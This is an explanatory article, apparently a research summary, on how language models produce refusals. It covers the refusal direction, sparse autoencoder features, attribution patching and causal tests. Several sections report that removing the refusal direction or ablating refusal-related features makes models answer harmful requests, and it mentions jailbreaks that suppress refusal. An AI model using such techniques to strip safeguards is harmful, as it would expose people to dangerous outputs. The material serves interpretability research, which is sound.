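# Tracing refusal in language models with sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs

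## Background: how a model refuses and what a feature is

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants also train them to decline some requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. A response that declines is called a refusal. Refusals are easy to recognize, but explaining how the network produces them is much harder, because it works through a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers that aren't labeled with what they represent.

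Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a trained network performs. To explain refusals, they try to split a model's internal activity into features, units that are active on few inputs and often match a concept a person can name. They then trace how features for weapons or fraud affect features that make a refusal more likely. They use the same tools to study jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would ordinarily refuse.

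### How a prompt becomes a refusal

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Every token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between layers. The vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The numbers at a given layer and position are called activations.

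Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions, so that in "How do I make a bomb?" something about "make" can reach the position of "bomb". MLP layers (the letters stand for "multi-layer perceptron") work within a single position. They consist of neurons, simple units that each take a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and pass it through a non-linear function. Leaving out some rescaling, one round of the two looks like this, where $z$ is the residual stream:

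$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(z), \qquad z'' = z' + \text{MLP}(z')$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It then selects one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Models learn to refuse mostly in the later stages of training. A model first learns to predict large amounts of ordinary text (pretraining). Its developer then trains it further on conversations and on judgements of which responses are better (fine-tuning), partly to teach it to decline harmful requests. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They report that fine-tuning makes it begin refusals with "I apologize", so they treat the first token, "I", as a proxy for the initial decision to refuse.

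*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the same regularity. It pairs a request for the steps to build a bomb with a request for the steps to build a cake. The first response begins with "I" and the second with "Here", so a researcher can measure a push towards refusal as a shift in probability from one token to the other. This measure is convenient but crude, because a refusal runs over many tokens and, as Yeo and colleagues warn, no single token identifies it accurately. Searching the whole response for stock phrases is also unreliable. They found that the absence of "I cannot help you" often did not mean that the model had complied.

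### The refusal direction

The best-known account of refusal inside a model concerns a single vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran harmful and harmless instructions through a model, recorded the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

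Here $H$ is the set of harmful prompts, $B$ is the set of harmless (benign) prompts, and $h(x)$ is the activation on prompt $x$. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as chat formatting, and leaves the refusal direction.

To remove the direction, the researcher subtracts the residual stream's component along $r$. Arditi and colleagues did this in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the models stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. These results are evidence that the direction causes refusal and is not merely correlated with it.

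*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, the write-up of a project that began as a two-week research sprint, turns the finding into a rough picture with three stages:

1. In the early and middle layers, the model computes from the prompt whether to refuse.
2. In the middle layers, the result enters the residual stream along the refusal direction, and attention spreads it over the token positions.
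3. Later layers read the signal, and if it is strong the output becomes refusing text.

Arditi and colleagues' experiments concern the second stage. They don't explain how the model gets from the words of a prompt to the signal, or how the signal leads to "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The vector $r$ doesn't show how the prompt produces the signal, because $r$ is the same whether the prompt is about a bomb or a phishing email.

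It is also unclear what $r$ represents. If the model refuses every harmful prompt in the sample and answers every harmless one, the subtraction cannot separate "this is harmful" from "decline now". Arditi and colleagues name the direction for its effect and allow that it may represent something like harm or danger. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formula but sorts prompts by whether the model refused them. This fits the name better, but the two meanings are still confounded as long as most refused prompts are also harmful. Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. They took a harmfulness direction from the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens just after it, and found that the harmfulness signal can persist when a jailbreak suppresses refusal.

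Later work also casts doubt on the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven sets of prompts, covering hate speech, help with crimes, questions too vague to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities and more. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to a right angle. Yet adding any one of the eleven directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The main difference was in how the model worded its refusals, with some directions producing talk of illegality and others a terse statement of confusion.

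So one direction is enough to control refusal, at least in the three models of roughly seven to nine billion parameters that Joad and colleagues tested. But more than one thing in the model may correspond to refusing, and to look for the others, researchers need smaller pieces than $r$.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes them hard to use as the pieces of an explanation, even though they are the obvious choice. A neuron that is active on "bomb" might also be active on citations and Korean text, so we could learn little from its activity about why the model refused.

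The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. This assumes that a feature is a direction in the space of activations, present to the extent that the activation points that way. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but if $n$ is large, it has room for far more that are almost at right angles. Features that are not at exact right angles interfere, so when one is active, its neighbours appear slightly active too.

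Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to make this trade. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, at angles to each other. Features stored this way interfere with each other, but two rare features seldom occur together. They saw much the same pattern with 80 features in 20 dimensions. These are tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say they don't know how much carries over to real models. If something similar does hold there, finding a feature means looking for a direction spread over many neurons.

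### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such directions. Researchers collect a model's activations on a large body of text and train the SAE to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set called the dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, or a "latent" in many papers.

The SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes how active each feature is:

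$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The vector $w_i$ and the number $c_i$ are learned, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's activity by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds everything up, together with a constant vector $b$. Whatever the sum fails to capture is the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$:

$$x = \underbrace{b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i}_{\hat{x}} + \varepsilon$$

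Training minimizes two costs at once:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term grows as the SAE's copy gets worse. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The second term includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because the SAE could otherwise make the penalty almost zero by making every activity tiny and every direction very long.

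For example, suppose the activation is $x = (3.1,\ 1.1,\ 1.7)$ and the dictionary has four features, one more than the activation has dimensions. To keep the arithmetic short, let $b$ be zero and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder.

| Feature | Direction $d_i$ | $d_i \cdot x$ | $c_i$ | Activity $f_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs | (1, 0, 0) | 3.10 | −0.10 | 3.00 |
| How-to requests | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.02 | −0.02 | 2.00 |
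| Baking | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Poetry | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.14 | −0.10 | 0 |

The baking feature gets a positive score of 0.50 only because its direction overlaps with the one for bombs. This is interference, and the negative $c_i$ filters it out. Two features remain active, and the decoder rebuilds

$$\hat{x} = 3 \times (1, 0, 0) + 2 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0,\ 1.2,\ 1.6)$$

which leaves an error of $(0.1,\ -0.1,\ 0.1)$. The squared error is 0.03. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is $0.1 \times (3 + 2) = 0.5$, for a total cost of 0.53. The gain is in legibility: three meaningless numbers have become "bombs, strongly; a how-to request, somewhat less; and a remainder".

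Real dictionaries are much bigger and leave larger errors. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be in the error, which nobody can interpret. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

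An SAE describes activity at one place in the model. To follow activity from layer to layer, researchers use transcoders, a related kind of sparse network that approximates what an MLP layer computes. They draw the connections between transcoder features as an attribution graph.

### Where a feature's label comes from

Training does not name features. A person or another language model has to name them, usually by looking at the texts that activate each feature most. For each feature they discuss, Templeton and colleagues show a few examples from the 20 texts that activate it most, shading each token by how strongly the feature responds to it. The strongest examples for one feature were essentially all mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, so they labeled it after the bridge. Yeo and colleagues rely on summaries that a language model wrote from the top examples. Such automatic labels can be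 wrong. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports one feature whose automatic label concerned protests and law enforcement, though its strongest examples were words related to death.

Finding a good label for a feature often takes some trial and error. The arXiv version of the Claude 3 Sonnet study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), describes a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python. The feature was not active on the same misspelling in English prose, but it was active on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, so "code error" was a better label than "typo". To check labels in bulk, the researchers had the language model Claude 3 Opus score about a thousand activations for each of several features, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched their labels very well and weak ones less so. The Golden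 Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other tourist attractions. The researchers had more trouble checking whether a feature is active every time its concept appears.

### Clamping, ablation and steering

Even an accurate label describes only what a feature responds to. To find out how the feature affects the output, researchers have to change its activity and observe the result.

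Clamping means setting a feature's activity to a chosen value while the model runs. When the researchers clamped the code-error feature to a high value on a correct program, Claude 3 Sonnet produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on a program with a bug, the model gave the output the program would have had without the bug. The label "code error" predicts both results, and it came from reading texts alone, before any clamping.

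Ablating a feature means clamping it to zero. In the toy case, ablating the bomb feature subtracts $3 \times (1, 0, 0)$ from the activation and leaves $(0.1,\ 1.1,\ 1.7)$, if we add the error back. Some experiments leave the error out. Joad and colleagues, for example, replace the whole activation with the decoder's output, so their ablations also discard whatever the dictionary did not capture.

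Steering means adding a vector to the activations during a run. The vector can be a feature's direction or another direction, such as $r$. Adding $2 \times (0.6, 0, -0.8)$ to the toy activation steers it towards baking and gives $(4.3,\ 1.1,\ 0.1)$. Many papers also use "feature steering" to mean clamping.

### Three kinds of feature in one request

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses the request "How do I make a bomb?" Lindsey and colleagues found that the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. These are harm features, which respond to a dangerous subject. One would expect them to be active on a newspaper report of a bombing too, even though nobody is asking for anything.

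Harmful-request features respond to harmful requests on many subjects. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they typically activate at the point in a human-assistant transcript where the human asks for something harmful or inappropriate. A request for help with a scam could activate the same harmful-request features as the bomb request without activating the weapons features.

Refusal features push the output towards declining, here by making "I" more likely as the first token. They are defined by this effect, so a list of top-activating texts can suggest that a feature is a refusal feature, but only an intervention can confirm it.

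The boundaries between these kinds of features are unclear in practice. Lindsey and colleagues group features for harmful requests with features for refusals in their account of the bomb request. Joad and colleagues found features whose labels concerned harm on one dataset and the model's limited abilities on another. Yeo and colleagues distrust labels for sorting features, so they sort them by the effects of intervening on them. On that basis, they conclude that the two models they studied, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, encode harm and refusal in separate sets of features.

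### Declining because the answer is unknown

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, and those responses may begin with the same token as a refusal of a harmful request. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. The model's response began with "I apologize", followed by an explanation that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

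Different features lead to this "I". Lindsey and colleagues found a group they label "can't answer". Features common to all human-assistant conversations switch this group on by default. A familiar name activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the group, so the model replies "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated those known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. They had to push the features well beyond their normal activity to get such effects, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

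Joad and colleagues reached a compatible result. After they removed the direction computed from safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were unanswerable for other reasons, such as a missing detail or an ability the model lacks. The separation is incomplete, however, since a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets of prompts suppressed every kind of refusal.

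## Choosing a dictionary and ranking candidate features

A dictionary for a single layer can hold tens of thousands of features or more, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with refusal. Finding the few that do requires choosing which dictionary to search and how to rank its features. Ranking cannot find a feature that the dictionary lacks, and a poor ranking rule can put unrelated features, such as those for programming syntax, at the top of the list.

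### The text a dictionary learns from

An SAE learns its features from whatever text researchers run through the model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested how much the choice of text matters for refusal. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same settings, number of features (32,768) and amount of text (400 million tokens). One SAE learned from the Pile, a large collection of mostly non-conversational text, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots. The researchers put the Pile text into the chat format too, so formatting alone can't explain the differences between the two SAEs.

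By the usual measures the two dictionaries were not far apart. On chat data, the chat-trained SAE explained 81% of the variance and the Pile-trained SAE explained 75%. The gap was much wider when Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild the refusal direction $r$. If we pass the harmful and harmless prompts through an SAE and subtract the averages, the constant $b$ cancels and leaves

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i(H) - \bar{f}_i(B)\right) d_i$$

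where $\bar{f}_i(H)$ is the average activity of feature $i$ at the last token of the harmful prompts, and $\bar{f}_i(B)$ is the same for the harmless ones. This turns the refusal direction into a weighted list of features. In a good dictionary the list should be short. The researchers kept only the features with the largest weights, refitted the weights to match $r$ as closely as possible, and measured the error that remained. It took more than 32 features from the Pile-trained SAE to beat a single feature from the chat-trained one.

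The chat-trained features were also easier to interpret. The two with the largest positive weights were active at the end of harmful requests, on the formatting tokens just before the model replies. The one with the largest negative weight was active on the same tokens after harmless requests. The top Pile-trained features included one for newlines, often in text about chemistry, and one that was often active at the end of the assistant's responses. The Pile-trained feature closest in direction to $r$ was active on words like "bomb" and "terrorists", so it looks like a harm feature. Someone using only that dictionary might conclude that refusal is little more than detecting alarming words.

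Kissane and colleagues suspect the cause is that web text seldom contains someone asking an assistant to help build a bomb, even though it mentions bombs fairly often. An SAE with a limited number of features does better to use them for something more common. If so, a much larger dictionary might also solve the problem, though they didn't try this. They call the work an interim report, and it covers one very small model, with one SAE per dataset.

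Two observations from Anthropic fit their result. Researchers who traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku noted that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE feature activity to recognize requests about bioweapons. The classifiers did better on most of their test sets when the SAE's training text contained extra biology. Using "Human" and "Assistant" tags consistently in the language model's training and in the text for the SAE and the classifier also helped.

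### Base models and chat models

Besides the text, a researcher has to choose which version of the model supplies the activations. The model that refuses is the chat model, which is made by further training a pretrained base model. Many public dictionaries come from base models, including the two collections Yeo and colleagues used, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Using them to study refusal assumes that a base model's features still describe the chat model.

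Kissane and colleagues had checked this assumption a few months earlier in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024). They replaced a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them and measured how much worse the model predicted text. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, the prediction loss was 1.70 with its original activations and 10.37 with the activations deleted. An SAE trained on the base model gave almost the same loss as one trained on the chat model, although it needed more active features per token.

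Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differ more than usual between the base and chat versions. It also failed on tokens with unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and were mostly the marker that opens a text. Training the Mistral base SAE further on chat-model activations from 5 million tokens fixed the failure on these tokens, and the resulting SAE was about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

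Prediction loss on ordinary text is a weak test of whether an SAE is suitable for studying refusal, because an SAE could do well on average and still lose whatever produces refusals. Yeo and colleagues instead tested how well SAEs reconstruct the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B. The base SAE's reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original direction, and further training the SAE on chat conversations raised this to 0.98. Kissane and colleagues' experiments on Qwen suggest that the training text matters more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile.

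In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. When they applied base SAEs to chat text, the unexplained share of variance rose by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's activations added another 2–3%. They propose that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones, which they call feature drift.

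The evidence for refusal comes from Gemma-2-2B. Two lists, one for the base model and one for the chat model, each contained the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful prompts. Both lists used the same dictionary, but only 5 features were on both. A weighted sum of the chat model's 64 features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base model's. The features that respond to harmful requests in the chat model were therefore already in a dictionary built from the base model, but they responded to other things in the base model. The similarity of 0.51 is still far from 1, partly because the method left out features that are more active on harmless prompts. Much of the direction may also be spread over features too minor to make the list.

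It is hard to say how far this conflicts with the scarcity of refusal features in Anthropic's pretraining-only dictionaries, because a feature can exist in a dictionary without looking like a refusal feature until someone runs the chat model on harmful requests. Researchers can study this with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both the base and chat models, so they can follow which concepts shift and which emerge during fine-tuning (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*).

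A dictionary made for the chat model is the safer choice where one exists. Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on the chat model that did better than the base SAEs in every setting, despite learning from a quarter as many tokens. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 (2025) includes a cross-layer transcoder made for the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. *CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used it to search for refusal features.

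The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes two SAEs trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. One is a standard SAE that processes each token separately. The other uses the average activation over a whole conversation turn, which leaves far fewer active features to read. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for distinguishing one turn from nine others (74% accuracy, versus 95% for the per-token features). Averaging also discards token positions, so a turn-averaged SAE can't show whether a harm feature was active on "bomb" before a refusal feature was active at the end of the prompt.

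### Four ranking rules

Yeo and colleagues compared four ways to rank features. In the formulas below, $f_{i,t}(x)$ is the activity of feature $i$ at token $t$ of prompt $x$.

**Activation difference** ranks features by how much more active they are on harmful prompts than on harmless ones:

$$s_i^{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \max_t f_{i,t}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \max_t f_{i,t}(x)$$

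Yeo and colleagues take each feature's highest activity in the prompt because averaging over the tokens worked much worse. The rule takes little compute, but it gives a high rank to any feature whose activity happens to differ between the two sets of prompts. Bricken and colleagues ran into this problem with their bioweapons data. Academic formatting instructions, such as word limits, were more common in the harmless half of their synthetic data, so a feature for those instructions counted as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless.

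**Cosine similarity** ranks features by how closely their directions match the refusal direction:

$$s_i^{\text{cos}} = \frac{d_i \cdot r}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

Once $r$ is known, this rule needs no further runs of the model. But it ignores whether a feature is ever active on the prompt, and it can miss a feature that points in a different direction but causes later layers to write along $r$. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses gradients to look for such features.

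**Attribution patching** estimates what would happen to the output if a feature took its value from another prompt. The exact version of the experiment, activation patching, needs a separate run for every feature. A researcher runs the model on a harmful prompt, replaces one feature's activity with its value on a matching harmless prompt, and records the change in

$$m = P(\text{Here}) - P(\text{I})$$

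where the probabilities are for the first token of the response. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a linear approximation:

$$s_i^{\text{AP}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\left(f_i^{\text{harmless}} - f_i^{\text{harmful}}\right)$$

The derivative measures how sensitive the output is to the feature, and the bracket measures how far the feature would move. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of every feature. A large positive score means the switch would push the model from "I" towards "Here", so the feature's value on the harmful prompt favours refusal.

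The **combined rule**, which Yeo and colleagues propose, uses cosine similarity to draw up a shortlist $C$ and attribution patching to rank it:

$$C = \bigcup_{l} \text{top-}K\left\{\cos(d_i^{\,l}, r)\right\}, \qquad s_i^{\text{comb}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{i,t}^{\text{AP}} \quad \text{for } i \in C$$

Here $l$ runs over the layers and $T$ is the number of tokens. They take the ten closest features from each layer, because a shortlist drawn from all layers together might leave out features that act on refusal indirectly. The final set for each prompt has twenty features.

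### An attribution-patching score by hand

The toy dictionary from the background section can serve again. On "How do I make a bomb?" the bombs feature had an activity of 3, the how-to feature 2 and the baking feature 0. Suppose that on "How do I make a cake?" the values are 0, 2 and 2. Suppose also that the model can only begin with "I" or "Here", and that the log-odds of "Here" are

$$z = 0.5\, f_{\text{how-to}} - f_{\text{bombs}} + 0.5\, f_{\text{baking}}$$

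On the bomb prompt, $z = 1 - 3 + 0 = -2$. This gives "Here" a probability of 0.12 and "I" a probability of 0.88, so $m = -0.76$. With two options, the derivative of $m$ with respect to $z$ is $2 \times P(\text{Here}) \times P(\text{I})$, which is about 0.21. The gradient of $m$ with respect to each feature is this derivative times the feature's coefficient in $z$.

| Feature | Bomb prompt | Cake prompt | Change | Gradient | Score |
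|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs | 3 | 0 | −3 | −0.21 | 0.63 |
| How-to requests | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Baking | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.21 |

The bombs feature ranks first, as it should. The how-to feature scores zero even though it affects the output, because it is equally active on both prompts. The choice of harmless prompt therefore determines which features the method can detect. The baking feature gets a positive score although it isn't active on the bomb prompt, so ablating it there would change nothing.

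Setting the bombs feature to 0 actually gives $z = 1$ and $m = 0.46$, a rise of 1.22, so the estimate of 0.63 is only about half the true value. It is too low because the model already gives "I" a fairly high probability at the starting point, and small changes in the feature's activation hardly move a probability that is close to 0 or 1. Yeo and colleagues reduce this error with integrated gradients, which averages the derivative over several points between the two activations (they use ten). With three points, at bombs activations of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the derivatives are −0.30, −0.47 and −0.47. Their average times −3 is 1.24, close to the true 1.22.

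Patching token by token also requires two prompts of the same length. "Bomb" can be swapped for "cake", but most real harmful requests have no such harmless counterpart. Yeo and colleagues therefore use the harmful prompt twice. They get the second set of activations by running it with the refusal direction removed, and they replace "Here" with the first token the model produces in that run. The method then works on any prompt, but even plain attribution patching now depends on the refusal direction.

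### Why the first token can mislead

The metric $m$ captures any influence on the choice between two particular tokens, even one that has little to do with refusal. "I" can begin "I'd be happy to help" as well as a refusal. "Here" can introduce a list of instructions, so a feature for lists or code might raise its probability whatever the subject. When Yeo and colleagues applied attribution patching to the whole Gemma dictionary, the top features often concerned creativity or programming syntax.

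The metric scores only a single token, so it also misses features that matter only from the fifth token of a refusal onwards. It can't distinguish a change that leads to a different answer from one that only leads to a different opening, such as "Unfortunately".

The shortlist in the combined rule is meant to remove irrelevant features before attribution patching ranks them. For example, it should exclude syntax features that happen to favour "Here", since these are unlikely to point along the refusal direction. It helps less with features that act late in a response, because attribution patching still scores every shortlisted feature by the first token. Yeo and colleagues therefore judge the final choice by whole responses of up to 256 tokens.

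### How the rules compared

For each rule, Yeo and colleagues reversed the effect of the top-ranked features during a run and had a classifier judge whether the model then complied. They used 100 harmful prompts from each of three standard collections. They took the effect of removing the refusal direction itself as an upper bound.

The combined rule found the features with the most effect on refusal in both models. Cosine similarity alone worked well on Llama-3.1-8B but failed on Gemma-2-2B, probably because it favoured features from around the layer where $r$ was measured. Plain attribution patching did poorly overall, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to its reliance on one token. The simpler rules generally did better on Llama than on Gemma. They think this may be due to the dictionaries, since the Llama SAEs allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once and the Gemma SAEs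 have no such limit. If so, the best ranking rule depends partly on the choice of dictionary.

They also measured how the interventions affected unrelated abilities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and science questions (ARC).

| Features chosen by | Gemma, maths | Llama, maths | Gemma, science | Llama, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
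| No intervention | 62.2 | 83.7 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Activation difference | 23.2 | 82.8 | 63.1 | 78.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 57.6 | 84.3 | 72.1 | 77.8 |
| Attribution patching | 60.0 | 85.5 | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Combined rule | 60.1 | 84.2 | 72.9 | 77.6 |
| Refusal direction removed | 59.8 | 84.4 | 69.4 | 81.1 |

Activation difference stands out for its effect on Gemma, which lost well over half of its correct answers in mathematics. The method must have picked features that the model uses for much more than refusing. The good figures for attribution patching are less impressive than they look, because features that have little effect on refusal may have little effect on anything else either. The combined rule caused no large losses, but on Llama its loss on the science questions was the largest of any method.

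Yeo and colleagues chose a separate set of twenty features for each prompt and tested them on that same prompt. They computed the refusal direction on those prompts too. They did this because they wanted to know which rule best isolates the features behind a given refusal, but it means we can't tell from the results whether features found on one set of requests would account for refusals of another.

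Encouragingly, when they later moved to a different collection of harmful prompts, more than 60% of a core set of refusal features they had found earlier turned up again. Such transfer isn't guaranteed, though. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, a study of how models recognize answerable questions, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) point out that a feature for an abstract property can show up differently from one context to the next.

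The comparison also depends heavily on the refusal direction, which supplies the shortlist, the replacement activations and the upper bound. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that their shortlist can only be as good as that direction. If refusal has parts that $r$ doesn't capture, as the eleven directions of Joad and colleagues suggest, the winning rule could miss them and still score best. On Gemma 3 1B, Kim and colleagues found that a feature's influence within a circuit, traced through other features to the output, identifies causal features better than its activation strength does.

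### When labels mislead

Selecting features from the ranked list by their labels would leave out some refusal features. One that Yeo and colleagues list for Llama has the automatic label "references to advertising and promotional content", so a search of the labels for "refusal" would miss it.

Labels can also be too specific. The April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the published displays of top-activating texts, one feature seemed to be about making bombs. The researchers then wrote prompts of their own and compared the feature's activity with the highest value in the display:

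| Prompt | Activity, as % of the highest in the display |
|---|---|
| A username containing "bomb" | 114.9 |
| A question about what "bomb" means in slang | 113.5 |
| A request for a meme about the bomb emoji | 111.6 |
| Python code defining a class called "Bomb" | 90.2 |
| "How to make a bomb" | 89.3 |

The feature responds to the word or symbol in almost any setting, and more strongly to a username than to the request its display suggested. The display was misleading because it came from a public dataset that was too narrow. If nearly every text containing "bomb" is about building one, a feature for the word looks the same as a feature for the request.

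A harmful-request feature in the same study was harder to interpret. Its activity was 78.8% of the maximum on "How do I make a bomb?" and 78.2% on a question about what is in *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a book known for its bomb recipes. The second question doesn't request instructions, though a model might understandably treat the two alike. Anthropic recommends asking which kinds of prompt a display might lack, and then trying them. This is important for explaining refusals because someone relying on a label from a narrow dataset could confuse "the model noticed the word 'bomb'" with "the model noticed a request to make a bomb".

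## Testing whether a feature causes refusal

A feature can be active on every refusal without affecting any of them, so a high rank on a list of candidates is a reason to test a feature, not evidence that it causes refusal. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from ordinary text completion. Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. One statistical method ranked features by how closely their activity was associated with the answer. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

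They also prove that observing a model on ordinary prompts does not, in general, determine what an intervention would do. For example, suppose two features, A and B, always occur together, both at 3 on harmful requests and both at 0 on harmless ones. Three models that use these features differently would then behave identically on every prompt:

| Log-odds of complying | On a harmful request | Same request, A ablated |
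|---|---|---|
| 1 − A | −2 | 1 |
| 1 − B | −2 | −2 |
| 1 − (A + B)/2 | −2 | −0.5 |

Only the ablation tells them apart, because it puts the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces.

Gradients, which attribution patching uses, provide some of the missing information. Across four models, Guo and colleagues found that gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of the cases where ablation had any effect. Linear probes, which fit the output to the feature's activity, were right in only 17–35%. But a gradient only estimates a feature's effect, and the only way to check that estimate is to intervene on the feature.

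### Three claims about a feature

"This feature causes refusal" can mean at least three things:

- **The feature is sufficient.** Raising it makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer.
- **The feature is necessary.** Ablating it makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.
- **The feature writes the first word.** Raising it makes a response open like a refusal, whatever comes next.

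A feature can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary, if another feature can also cause it. A feature that produces only the first word of a refusal can look sufficient if researchers measure only the first token. Sets of features can also be necessary or sufficient, and researchers run similar tests on whole circuits.

### What a causal test needs

The intervention has to take place in the original model and change as little as possible besides the feature. An ablation should therefore keep the SAE's reconstruction error, because removing it might change the model's behaviour by deleting something the SAE never captured.

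The test also needs a control with random features, since damaging a model in almost any way might stop it from refusing. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ablated a large set of refusal-aligned features in Gemma-2-9B, and the model gave coherent harmful answers to 22% of the prompts it had refused. When they ablated the same number of random features, it did so for 1.5%.

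The random features should disturb the model about as much as the chosen ones. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, so ablating random ones can easily disturb the model too little. In Luo and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-27B, the random ablation changed the activations by about 2% of their size, compared with about 28% for the chosen one. A null result from such a small change is weak evidence that the choice of features matters.

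Next, the researcher has to judge whole responses, and both of the usual automatic methods can misclassify them. Phrase matching, which Yeo and colleagues found unreliable, counts gibberish as compliance, along with refusals that use none of the listed phrases. It also counts an apology followed by an answer as a refusal.

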